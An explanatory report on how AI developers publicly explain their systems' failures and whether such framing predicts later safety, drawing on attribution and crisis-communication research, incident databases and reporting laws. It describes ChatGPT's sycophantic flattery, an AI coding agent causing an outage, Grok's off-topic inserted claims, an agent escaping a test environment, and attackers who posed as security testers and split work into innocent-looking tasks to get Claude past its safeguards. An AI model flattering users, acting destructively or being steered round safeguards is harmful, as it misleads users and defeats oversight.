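# How AI developers explain their own failures in public, and whether the explanations predict safety

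## Failure accounts and what it means for them to predict safety

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers sometimes have to explain in public why their systems went wrong, and their explanations vary widely. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its chatbot, ChatGPT, flatter people, confirm their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. A week later it published a long explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, though some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, and wrote afterwards that "this was the wrong call".

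Amazon, by contrast, denied in February 2026 that AI was at fault. The Financial Times had reported that the company's own AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at Amazon Web Services, its cloud computing division. In a reply that the technology news site GeekWire described as "unusually pointed", Amazon admitted to one outage, in December 2025, and attributed it to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

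Many readers will trust OpenAI's statement more than Amazon's. A separate, factual question is whether OpenAI's statement gives them any reason to expect the company to have fewer failures or handle them better.

### The basic terms

An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or could easily have done so. The AI Incident Database, a public archive that relies mostly on press reports, also covers both, indexing "harms or near harms". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, uses a narrower definition. Its *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) counts an event as an incident only if it led to harm, directly or indirectly, and calls an event that could lead to harm a "hazard".

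The wider meaning suits a question about future safety because it includes near misses, incidents in which people escaped serious harm wholly or partly by luck. If a coding agent deletes a hospital's appointment list and a technician happens to have copied it that morning, the agent has failed just as badly as it would have without the copy.

A public account is everything a company says openly about an incident, including later corrections. OpenAI's account of the flattery problem therefore includes at least two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which came out later the same week. In a note on the second post, the software developer Simon Willison welcomed it as much more in-depth than the first, which he had found "relatively thin". Anyone who read only the first post would have judged the company differently.

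Framing is a company's choice of what to stress, what to leave out and what to name as the cause of a failure. Attribution is the part of framing that names the cause, which may be inside the company (its design, tests or decisions) or outside it (users, attackers, suppliers, chance). Amazon attributed its outage to a badly set permission. In the rest of its framing, it stressed that the outage hit one service in one of 39 geographic regions and that no customer had contacted the company about it. It left out what the AI tool, Kiro, had done and how long the outage lasted, which press reports such as Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) put at 13 hours.

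### Three properties of a cause

Attribution theory is a psychological theory of how people explain success and failure. Weiner (1985) argued in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion* that the causes people name differ in three basic ways: locus (whether the cause lies inside or outside the person who failed), stability (whether it lasts), and controllability (whether anyone could have acted otherwise).

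Each property was included because it distinguishes causes that the others do not. Talent and effort are both internal to a person, but talent stays roughly constant while effort varies. Mood and effort are both internal and variable, but people can decide to try harder and mostly cannot decide to be cheerful. When researchers later asked people to rate or sort causes and looked for patterns in the answers, most of the studies found the same three properties.

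In an invented example, a pharmacy's chatbot tells a customer to take twice the safe dose of a painkiller, and the customer spends a night in hospital. The chatbot's developer investigates and might name any of the following causes, several of which could be true at once.

| Cause the developer names | Inside or outside the developer | Lasting or temporary | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
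| "We have no test for answers about doses" | Inside | Lasting | The developer |
| "An engineer loaded the wrong settings that evening" | Inside | Temporary | The engineer, or whoever let one person do it alone |
| "Language models sometimes invent figures" | Inside | Lasting | Nobody, on the developer's telling |
| "The customer typed pounds into a box for kilograms" | Outside | Temporary | The customer |
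| "Our supplier's drug list has the wrong dose" | Outside | Lasting, until the supplier corrects it | The supplier |
| "A power cut garbled one reply" | Outside | Temporary | Nobody |

Most of these labels are open to argument. For example, the mishap with the customer who typed pounds becomes a design fault if the form accepts any number without checking the units. The events are the same, but the cause is now internal, lasting and well within the developer's control. Weiner (2018) notes that people can disagree about the properties of a single cause, and that a cause outside one person's control may be within somebody else's.

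Of the three properties, stability matters most for a forecast. People expect a failure to repeat when they think its cause will last, whether that cause is internal or external, and Weiner notes that earlier work wrongly attributed this effect to locus. So a developer who accepts blame for an engineer's one-off mistake is telling customers not to expect a repeat, while one who blames a supplier's faulty list is, perhaps unintentionally, telling them that the failure will happen again.

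Controllability affects how people feel about a failure. They feel anger if somebody could have prevented it and sympathy if nobody could, which gives a company a motive to cite unpreventable causes. Theories of crisis response start from much the same observation. The theory may not fully apply to company statements, though, because much of its evidence comes from students and teachers reporting what they believed had caused school results. A company's staff write its statements for an audience and may believe something else.

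### Five kinds of account

The simplest response to a failure is to say nothing, which leaves journalists, courts and victims to name the cause. How often this happens depends a lot on where one looks. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) found that the responsible party had made a public statement in 541 of 1,060 recorded AI incidents, or 51%. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) looked at a much narrower channel, US securities filings, and found that companies had themselves reported only 33 of 1,901 incidents there, or 1.7%.

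In a success framing, the company presents the incident as proof of capability, good detection or learning. Amazon did a little of this when it ended its statement by praising two decades of "high operational excellence" in reviewing its own errors.

Outside blame attributes a failure to users, operators, attackers or a single employee. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the chatbot's instructions.

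In an edge-case framing, the developer admits the fault but says it occurs only in rare or unusual conditions. Google came close to this after its Gemini chatbot drew racially diverse Nazis. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), the company admitted to inaccuracies in "some historical image generation depictions" and maintained that showing a wide range of people was generally good.

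Ownership means the company names its own decisions as causes and says what will change. OpenAI wrote that its launch process had no test for sycophancy, that it should have paid closer attention to its expert testers, and that behaviour problems would be able to block future launches.

*Accounts* (Scott and Lyman, 1968) gives an older and coarser division from sociology, sorting explanations of untoward behaviour into excuses and justifications. People who offer an excuse admit that the act was bad but play down their responsibility for it, while people who offer a justification accept responsibility but deny that the act was bad. Outside blame is an excuse, success framing is usually a justification, and an edge-case framing can be closer to either. Ownership is neither, which may be why it seems unusual to people.

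Real statements usually mix more than one kind of explanation. Amazon blamed a user, described the event as "extremely limited", praised its own review process and announced a fix, compulsory peer review before staff get access to live systems. The user was an Amazon employee, so the cause it named was outside the AI tool but within the company. xAI blamed a rogue change and conceded in the same statement that someone had got round its code review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). A later Amazon statement, about outages on its shopping site, is harder still to classify. Amazon attributed one outage to user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far, and called the cause "unrelated to AI". It also disclosed that an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an out-of-date internal wiki.

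Any of the five can be honest. Gizmodo, in an article critical of Amazon, agreed that a person could have made the same error as Kiro, and objected only that an AI agent had made it. Some failures really are rare, and a company may be silent because nobody there has noticed anything. A company can also take ownership of only part of a failure. OpenAI explained in detail why it decided to launch, but on how training had produced the flattery it offered only an "early assessment" that several changes "may have played a part".

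A true account of a failure does not guarantee that the developer is safe. A developer can correctly say that a customer misused its product, do nothing to make the misuse harder, and have the same incident a month later.

### What would count as prediction

The way a company explains an incident predicts safety if knowing it improves forecasts of how the company will fare with later incidents. Four outcomes are measurable, at least in principle.

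Recurrence is a later incident at the same company with the same kind of cause. Whoever measures it has to decide what counts as the same kind, and that decision can determine the result. The decision is occasionally easy because the company gives the same explanation twice. When xAI attributed an incident in May 2025 to an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, The Decoder (2025) pointed out that the company had given the same explanation for an incident in February.

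Another outcome is how long a company takes to detect and contain its next incident. According to OpenAI's timeline, the rollout began on Thursday 24 April, and by Sunday staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full reversal, which took about 24 hours. Detecting the problem therefore took about three days, and removing it took roughly two more.

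Researchers can also score the speed and completeness of a developer's next disclosure. OpenAI published its full explanation a week after the rollout finished, while Amazon responded publicly about two months after its outage, once a newspaper had reported on it. To score completeness, researchers can use the AI Incident Database's description of a company response. The company must at least acknowledge the incident directly, and it may also explain what happened, why, and what it is doing to prevent another.

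The last measure of safety is harm, meaning how many people a company's later incidents hurt and how badly. Raw totals are misleading because a product with 500 million weekly users, as OpenAI reported for ChatGPT in spring 2025, will be involved in more harmful incidents than one with ten thousand.

All four measures are flawed because outsiders mostly see the incidents that companies disclose or journalists find. A frank company can therefore look worse than a secretive one with an identical record. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that incident databases omit incidents the press doesn't cover and over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

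Explanations can also appear to predict safety only because companies explain different types of failure differently. In a hypothetical set of 100 incidents, companies accepted responsibility for 40, and 8 of those (20%) recurred within a year. They blamed outsiders for the other 60, and 24 of those (40%) recurred. The gap could come entirely from the type of failure if companies tend to accept responsibility for small bugs that are easy to repair and blame outsiders for stubborn problems such as fraud. A fair test would compare similar failures at companies with similar products and past records.

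### Three possible links between framing and safety

Suppose a gap survives such a test. There are still different reasons why it might exist, and they lead to different advice.

One possibility is that the way a company explains a failure affects its later safety. Weiner observed that assigning a cause gives people a guide to what to do next. A company that publicly blames inadequate tests will probably write better ones, while a company that blames careless users will probably write a warning label. If so, pressing companies to own their failures would make their products safer. Research on mining gives this some indirect support. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, though that study concerned disclosure rather than the wording of explanations.

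A company's framing of its failures may instead result from its safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how it treats hazards and bad news. A company where engineers report faults early and managers listen would both give franker accounts and repeat fewer failures, without either causing the other. Outsiders could then use frank accounts as a sign of safety, but only while companies were free to choose their words, because careless companies would also learn to write frankly if regulators required it.

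Something similar seems to have happened in cybersecurity. Allmendinger and colleagues review studies that found companies' disclosures of cyber risk were associated with later breaches. The association weakened after 2011, when guidance from the US Securities and Exchange Commission led companies to disclose such risks even if they had little exposure to them.

Or the framing may reflect only legal and public relations advice. OpenAI is again a useful example, because it has addressed different audiences. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued the company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that OpenAI told the court in November that ChatGPT had not caused his death. The filing pointed in part to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use", as quoted by TechSpot. On the same day OpenAI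 published a more sympathetic blog post about the case. The same company had written "this was the wrong call" half a year earlier. It had also announced parental controls and alerts for teenagers in distress after the suit began, according to Carrier Management (2025). Its court filing would have been a poor guide to what it was changing in the product.

Broader figures partly support that reading. Among the incidents that Xiao and colleagues coded, AI companies made public statements in 489 and changed a system's design in 109. The researchers conclude that such statements often serve to manage reputation. They also acknowledge that companies make internal changes that the press never reports, so the true gap between statements and changes is probably smaller than in these figures.

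The three links can operate together, and their relative strength can vary between companies. Telling them apart would take different kinds of evidence: cases where an outside body forced a company to change its wording, information about how staff handle bad news internally, and comparisons of what one company tells a court, its customers and its investors about the same event.

No published study appears to have tested directly whether an AI developer's framing of one failure predicts its handling of the next. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as "nascent". Xiao and colleagues put denials, justifications and apologies into a single category, so the three cannot be compared. Richards and colleagues looked at what companies said, but 97% of the reports that the AI Incident Database had tagged as responses were not official responses from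 a developer or deployer. Allmendinger and colleagues came closest to such a test by following companies' filings from before an incident to after it. They checked whether the filings named the relevant type of risk, and found that in half the cases they never did. Their study did not cover how companies explained the incidents, whether their products became safer, or any developer that files no reports with the US regulator, including OpenAI.

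## Which AI failures get a public explanation

Researchers can compare explanations only for failures that someone has explained publicly. These failures are few and unusual, because several people inside a company can keep an incident private and most of them have a reason to.

### From discovery to statement

Companies learn of their failures in very different ways, which affect how much control they have over disclosure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with American and European AI laws, lists automated monitoring, warnings from employees, feedback from users, notices from regulators or the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform. If a monitoring tool finds a fault, only a few employees know about it, so the company can decide whether to disclose it. But by the time a journalist calls, someone outside the company already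 has a version of the story, and the company can only decide whether to add its own.

Staff then decide whether the event counts as a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to tell. A response team contains the harm and looks for the cause. Finally, the company works out whether the law requires it to report the incident and whether other "external outreach" is advisable. OpenAI's framework has no test for when outreach is advisable, so the company must use its own judgement about telling the public.

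At a large company, executives usually decide whether to explain a failure publicly together with lawyers, communications staff and the engineers who understand the fault. Any explanation they publish has to serve readers who want different things from it.

Lawyers want a public explanation that a plaintiff cannot use. Under the US federal rules of evidence, people who sue a company generally cannot use its later repairs to prove negligence, but they can use what it said about its own fault. A cautious lawyer can therefore approve the repair but delete the sentence about why the product needed it.

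Investors want to know what the failure will cost and whether it threatens the next product. Customers want to know whether it affected them, what to do now and whether it will happen again. Regulators look for patterns across companies. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning as the first purpose of incident reports and accountability as the second.

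In the example of the pharmacy chatbot that recommended a double dose, the sentence "we have no test for answers about doses" would be the most useful one to a regulator, but also the one a lawyer would most want to remove.

### Which incidents draw a response

Since 2023 the editors of the AI Incident Database have tagged news reports that contain a response from whoever built or ran the system. Richards and colleagues analysed all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025, along with 4,743 reports about them, and found that only 48 incidents had a tagged response. Among incidents added since the tagging began, 5.8% had one.

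The 5.8% is far below the 51% that Xiao and colleagues found in their set of incidents, probably because the two teams counted different things. It is also a poor measure of how often companies explain themselves. Only five of the tagged reports were official statements that a company had volunteered, and editors often tagged the reactions of victims, parents and politicians instead, which inflates the figure. Editors have presumably also missed some genuine statements, which may lower it.

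Many of the other tagged reports quoted companies answering questions from journalists or regulators, and the companies often blamed a supplier or a user. After reporters accused Sports Illustrated of publishing AI-written articles under invented names, its publisher said a supplier had assured it that humans wrote the articles. When a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than its developer had advertised, the developer pointed out that customers could adjust it.

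The few statements that companies volunteered had a different tone. In them, the companies promised to learn and improve, but none explained what it was learning or what it would do differently. All of these statements concerned failures too obvious to deny. Microsoft issued one after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016. Another was a "Field Incident Report" about a security robot that had collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre.

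The channel may influence the framing. A spokesperson with an hour to answer a hostile question is more likely to blame someone else than a vice-president with a week to write a blog post is. This is little more than a guess, since there are only five official statements, but any study comparing the two kinds of text would have to allow for it.

Richards and colleagues also looked at what made a response more likely. Surprisingly, responses were not more common when the organisation responsible was known. Incidents in which one organisation both built and ran the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with responses. Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or run the system made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with responses. Most of these involved deepfakes, and the people responding were victims and lawmakers. One case, in which students at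 a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their classmates, accounts for 21 tagged responses. The figures are therefore better evidence of what provokes a public reaction than of what leads developers to respond.

Companies' responses also seemed to depend on who was harmed. Microsoft wrote a blog post after Tay had offended users, but when one of its systems harmed another organisation, it opened a formal inquiry within a month. The law mattered as well. The database has seven incidents with responses in which a company harmed users with a system it had both built and run. In three of them, authorities held the company to account, in some cases under existing trading or data laws. In the other four, the company mostly did little, such as acknowledging the problem or temporarily switching off a feature. The database records no responses from large technology companies when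 another business had deployed their language models. Each of these comparisons rests on a handful of cases, so they are worth testing on a larger sample.

The database is also a biased sample, partly because it depends on the press. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial incidents. Most of what they cover never reaches the database, and a handful of people each submitted hundreds of the reports. One of these people told the researchers that they stop looking for articles about an incident when new ones add nothing or when time runs out. Counts from the database therefore reflect the habits of reporters and volunteers at least as much as the behaviour of AI systems.

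The biggest gap in the data on public explanations is the incidents that companies discover internally and never disclose. Suppose a company has 100 incidents, the press discovers five, and the company explains one of those. Its response rate is 20% in the database but 1% in reality. Nobody outside the company can calculate the second figure, and comparisons between companies are also less reliable because they differ in how much they disclose.

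### Theories of the crisis statement

Once a company has decided to speak, two theories from communication research help to describe what it writes.

The communication scholar William Benoit set out the older one, image repair theory, in the 1990s. He began by observing that an accuser makes two claims, that something bad happened and that the accused is responsible for it. The accused can dispute either claim or accept both. Benoit sorted the possible replies into five strategies, some with several forms. The right-hand column applies them to the pharmacy chatbot.

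| Benoit's strategy | Forms it can take | What the developer might write |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Simple denial; shifting the blame | "The supplier's drug list was wrong" |
| Evading responsibility | Provocation; lack of information or control; accident; good intentions | "Nobody could have foreseen this question" |
| Reducing offensiveness | Praising oneself; minimising the harm; comparing it with something worse; appealing to a higher goal; attacking the accuser; compensation | "The chatbot has answered two million questions safely" |
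| Corrective action | Repairing the damage or preventing a repeat | "We now block answers about doses" |
| Mortification | Admitting fault and asking forgiveness | "We launched without testing this, and we are sorry" |

Ownership, as the first section used the term, combines the last two rows, but a company can apologise without changing anything. It can also change a great deal without admitting anything, which the rules of evidence encourage.

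Timothy Coombs's situational crisis communication theory, best known from a 2007 paper, builds on the attribution theory described earlier, but goes further and recommends a response. A manager first estimates how much responsibility people will assign to the company. They will assign little if the company is a victim, for instance of sabotage or a false rumour, more if the crisis was an accident such as a technical fault, and a lot if the company could have prevented it. The manager then raises the estimate if the company has had similar crises before or has a record of treating people badly.

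The last step is to match the response to the estimate, with more responsibility calling for a more accommodating reply. Coombs sorted the main responses into three groups. A company can deny the crisis, by attacking the accuser, saying there is no crisis or finding a scapegoat. It can diminish the crisis, with an excuse or a justification. Or it can rebuild its reputation, by compensating people or apologising. It can supplement any of these by reminding people of its past good works, praising them for their help, or pointing out that it is a victim too. Before any of this, Coombs wanted companies to tell people how to protect themselves and to express concern for those affected.

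AI failures are hard to place on this scale. Choi (2024) points out in *The Role of Ethics of Care Messaging in AI Crisis Communication* that technical errors count as accidents under the theory, but harmful AI behaviour often comes from flawed training data or badly chosen incentives. Under the theory, an excuse may be enough if the public sees a biased hiring tool as a glitch, but the company should apologise if the public sees it as the product of a careless decision. This gives companies a reason to describe their failures as glitches.

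Coombs's advice could also make it harder to study whether apologies predict safety. A company that followed it would apologise more readily after a second similar accident than after the first. Apologies would then be more common at companies with worse records, even if apologising did no harm and perhaps helped.

Neither list has a place for silence, which is one of the most common responses to AI incidents.

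### What crisis research measures

Researchers have applied these ideas to AI, but they mostly measured outcomes for reputation. Prahl and Goh (2021) reviewed 23 AI failures, what the companies said about them and how the media covered them. Several of the standard strategies seemed to work and others tended to fail. They also identified a newer strategy, "mirroring", in which a company exploits the uncertainty about who is accountable for an AI system. *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures* (Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues, 2025) describes mirroring as attributing the failure to the public's misuse of the technology.

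In a review like this, it is hard to separate the effect of a statement from the effect of the failure. A minor fault may get a casual denial and mild coverage, while a fatal one gets an apology and months of bad press. Experiments avoid this problem by showing every participant the same failure.

Choi gave 532 people an account of an AI crisis at Hexxa, an invented company. Each person read one of nine versions, which combined a denial, an excuse or an apology with high, low or no care for other people. The apology did more for the company's reputation and its relationship with the public than the denial or the excuse. But the direct effects of the three strategies were often not statistically significant, and expressions of care improved the results for all of them, including denial.

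Jimenez Barreto and colleagues tested mirroring directly on 586 Americans. Participants read a news story about an airline chatbot's failure, then a reply in which the airline blamed its customers. Some replies also expressed sympathy for them. When the news story blamed someone other than the customers, the airline's reputation averaged 3.46 on a seven-point scale without sympathy and 4.29 with it. Because every reply blamed customers, the experiment cannot show whether an honest apology would have done better.

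These studies are useful to a public relations department, but they can't show which companies will be safer. Hexxa is fictional, so it has no later safety record to check. Prahl and Goh studied real companies, but they looked at the public response rather than later failures. A warm, well-judged apology would presumably improve a careless company's reputation about as much as a careful one's.

### Cruise and the missing fact

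On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and steered the car towards the kerb, as it would after a minor crash. The woman was under the car and was dragged about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

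Cruise told the press that a hit-and-run driver had struck a pedestrian and thrown her in front of its car, which had braked hard to reduce the impact. This was true, but it left out that the car then dragged her, the part of the event for which Cruise's software was most clearly to blame. Staff soon learned about the dragging, but the company kept giving reporters the same statement.

Cruise handled officials in much the same way. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators and city officials the day after the crash. At those meetings, Cruise staff played, or tried to play, a video of the whole crash, intending to rely on it instead of describing what happened. Connection problems disrupted some of the showings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging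 aloud.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to officials, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators. The leaders had been preoccupied with correcting news reports that their car, rather than the human driver, had caused the crash. The finding on intent deserves some caution because Cruise paid for the investigation, though the firm's other findings were unflattering to the company.

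California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and the chief executive resigned the following month. Cruise later paid $112,500 to the state's utilities commission and $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator over incomplete reports. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Losing the permits probably cost Cruise much more than these three payments, which total about $2.1 million.

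A researcher who had only Cruise's press statement would have classified it as blaming an outside party and found every sentence accurate. The problem with the statement becomes clear only when it is compared with the video or the crash data. This limits what researchers can learn from coding the wording of statements, particularly for AI systems whose logs only the developer holds. The case provides little evidence on whether explanations predict safety, because there is no comparable later record. Cruise never resumed carrying the public without a driver in the car, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

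### What companies must report

The penalties at Cruise depended heavily on an existing duty to report crashes to regulators. Lawmakers have since written similar duties for AI more generally. These duties differ in what they cover, who must receive the report and how soon it is due.

The European Union's AI Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or in medical devices, and for the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 73* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, gives a general limit of 15 days and shorter limits for the worst cases. For the general-purpose models, the Act as reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 55* requires reports "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can choose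 to sign, sets this limit in days.

In the United States, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's RAISE Act both cover developers of frontier models, which are trained with very large amounts of computing power. New York's final reporting rules are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline for the first report |
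|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Market surveillance authority in the country of the incident | 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death; 15 days otherwise |
| EU code, most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm |
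| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act | A new state oversight office | 72 hours; within 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |

Not all of these duties are fully in effect. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The timing for high-risk systems is less clear. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not postpone the reporting duty, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start only in December 2027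 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Until then, the duty probably applies to few systems.

When a reporting deadline starts matters nearly as much as its length. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident. New York's can start earlier, once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company gains less by putting off a firm conclusion.

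Many of the failures that people argue about fall outside these laws. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers death or injury from stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) or from loss of control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its own developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. ChatGPT's flattery and Grok's remarks about South Africa would almost certainly not count. Europe's code is broader, but as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out, it has no obvious category for the thousands of posts that OpenAI's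 agents wrote on a dormant German wiki.

The rules also differ on whether a report must explain the cause. California and New York require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, but not a cause. A signatory to the European code must describe the chain of events in its first report and update an unresolved case at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, it must submit a final report with a root cause analysis, covering any safeguards that failed and any related near misses it has detected. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must inform the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

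All of this information goes to officials, and none of these reporting rules requires a developer to explain a particular incident to the public. California and New York exempt the reports from their public records laws and will instead publish yearly summaries without company names, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. European authorities must also respect confidentiality.

The California Legislature kept the reports confidential because it was concerned that publishing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. Signatories to the European code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", although the law firm network act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, doubts whether this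 will hold in practice. But outsiders will not be able to compare a company's public account with what it told the regulator, and that comparison is why the omission at Cruise came to matter so much.

California's law prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A misleading account of an ordinary failure, such as a deleted database or an abusive chatbot, would probably not break this rule.

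## Presenting a failure as a success or a lesson

A company can often present a failure as proof of good detection, capability or learning without saying anything false. Whether that is fair depends on facts the company can easily leave out of its statement, as Cruise did.

### A test for success claims

A developer can truthfully say that nobody was harmed whether its safeguards worked or the customer was just lucky. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot again recommends a double dose of painkiller, but this time the customer doesn't take it. If the developer's own filter flagged the reply and staff phoned the customer within minutes, the developer can reasonably say that its safeguards worked. If the customer's sister, a nurse, happened to see the reply and objected, the safeguards failed.

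To support a claim about its safeguards, a company has to say who noticed the problem, how long it had been going on, what damage it had done and what stopped it from getting worse. Ideally it also estimates how much its safeguards miss, because a company whose monitor detects one attack in ten can still publish true accounts of the attacks it caught without mentioning the other nine.

Claims about capability are most convincing when outsiders can test the system. If they can't, the company can describe the conditions of its own tests, including how much help people gave the system and what it got wrong. Readers also need to know what older or cheaper systems could do with the same time and money. Even a well-supported claim about capability doesn't show that the company can control the system. When an AI agent escapes from a locked test environment, the escape is impressive, but it also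 means the environment failed to contain the agent.

A company that says it learned from a failure should be able to name what it changed and show that the change works. Engineers can test the change first on the original failure, then on failures they had not seen when they designed the fix. The best evidence is the company's later record, which does not exist yet if the company is writing a week after the event.

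### How people interpret near misses

People tend to treat a lucky escape as a success, which makes the role of luck hard to see. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure differed significantly.

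In a second set of studies, the participants made the decisions themselves, operating a simulated Mars rover day by day and weighing progress against damage to its wheels. Dillon and Tinsley gave them data on past failures, but showed only some of them an extra paragraph about near misses. Those who read it took more risks.

Dillon and Tinsley concluded that participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. A lower estimate could have been sensible, because a hazard that keeps passing without harm may be less dangerous than it looked.

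The effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied people with varying expertise in the hazards as they made choices about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this and encouraged more precautions.

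When a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, residents can conclude that the city copes well with hurricanes or that only the weather saved it. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls a near miss "resilient" when people interpret it the first way and "vulnerable" when they interpret it the second way.

An upbeat account of a failure may even be worse than no account. In a later hurricane experiment, *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) found that people who had heard about a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than people who had heard nothing or people who had heard about a near miss with obvious bad consequences. Hearing about the harmless near miss made people more optimistic but didn't change their general appetite for risk.

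If the same applies inside companies, a developer that describes a lucky escape as proof of good safeguards could make its own staff less careful. It may well not apply, because the participants were individuals making decisions in experiments, and engineers who read their employer's blog usually know much more about the incident than the blog contains. However, Tinsley argues that organisations often fail to learn from near misses, partly because of dysfunctional leadership and partly because of this basic psychology.

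### Foam strikes before the Columbia accident

NASA's space shuttle programme is the best-known example. Pieces of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's external fuel tank during launch and hit the orbiter, which carried the crew. The original design rules did not allow any such impacts. Yet the board that later investigated the Columbia accident found that foam came off on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which it had usable images. Each time the orbiter landed safely, and managers came to regard the damage as a maintenance problem.

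In October 2002, a large piece of foam dented one of the booster rockets during the launch of the shuttle Atlantis. Managers asked for a study of the cause but declined to classify the event as an in-flight anomaly, a label that would have put more pressure on them to resolve it before flying again. They let the next shuttle fly, partly because foam had come off before without disaster.

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and about 82 seconds later foam from the same part of the tank hit its left wing. Engineers asked for images of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue them, and many thought foam could not seriously threaten the orbiter. During re-entry on 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

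The safe landings were evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than they seemed. If foam had a 1% chance of destroying the orbiter on each flight, NASA would have had about an even chance of completing 65 such flights safely. Managers had also seen that a large piece could come off, and where it hit was partly chance. The gradual acceptance of warnings like these is known as the normalisation of deviance (discussed in a later section).

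### Anthropic's espionage report

AI developers face the same choice of interpretation. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described how a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent to break into computer networks. Anthropic titled its public summary *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and in the full report it introduced the case as a campaign "we identified and disrupted".

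The attackers pretended to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing defences. They also split the operation into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, by Anthropic's estimate, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

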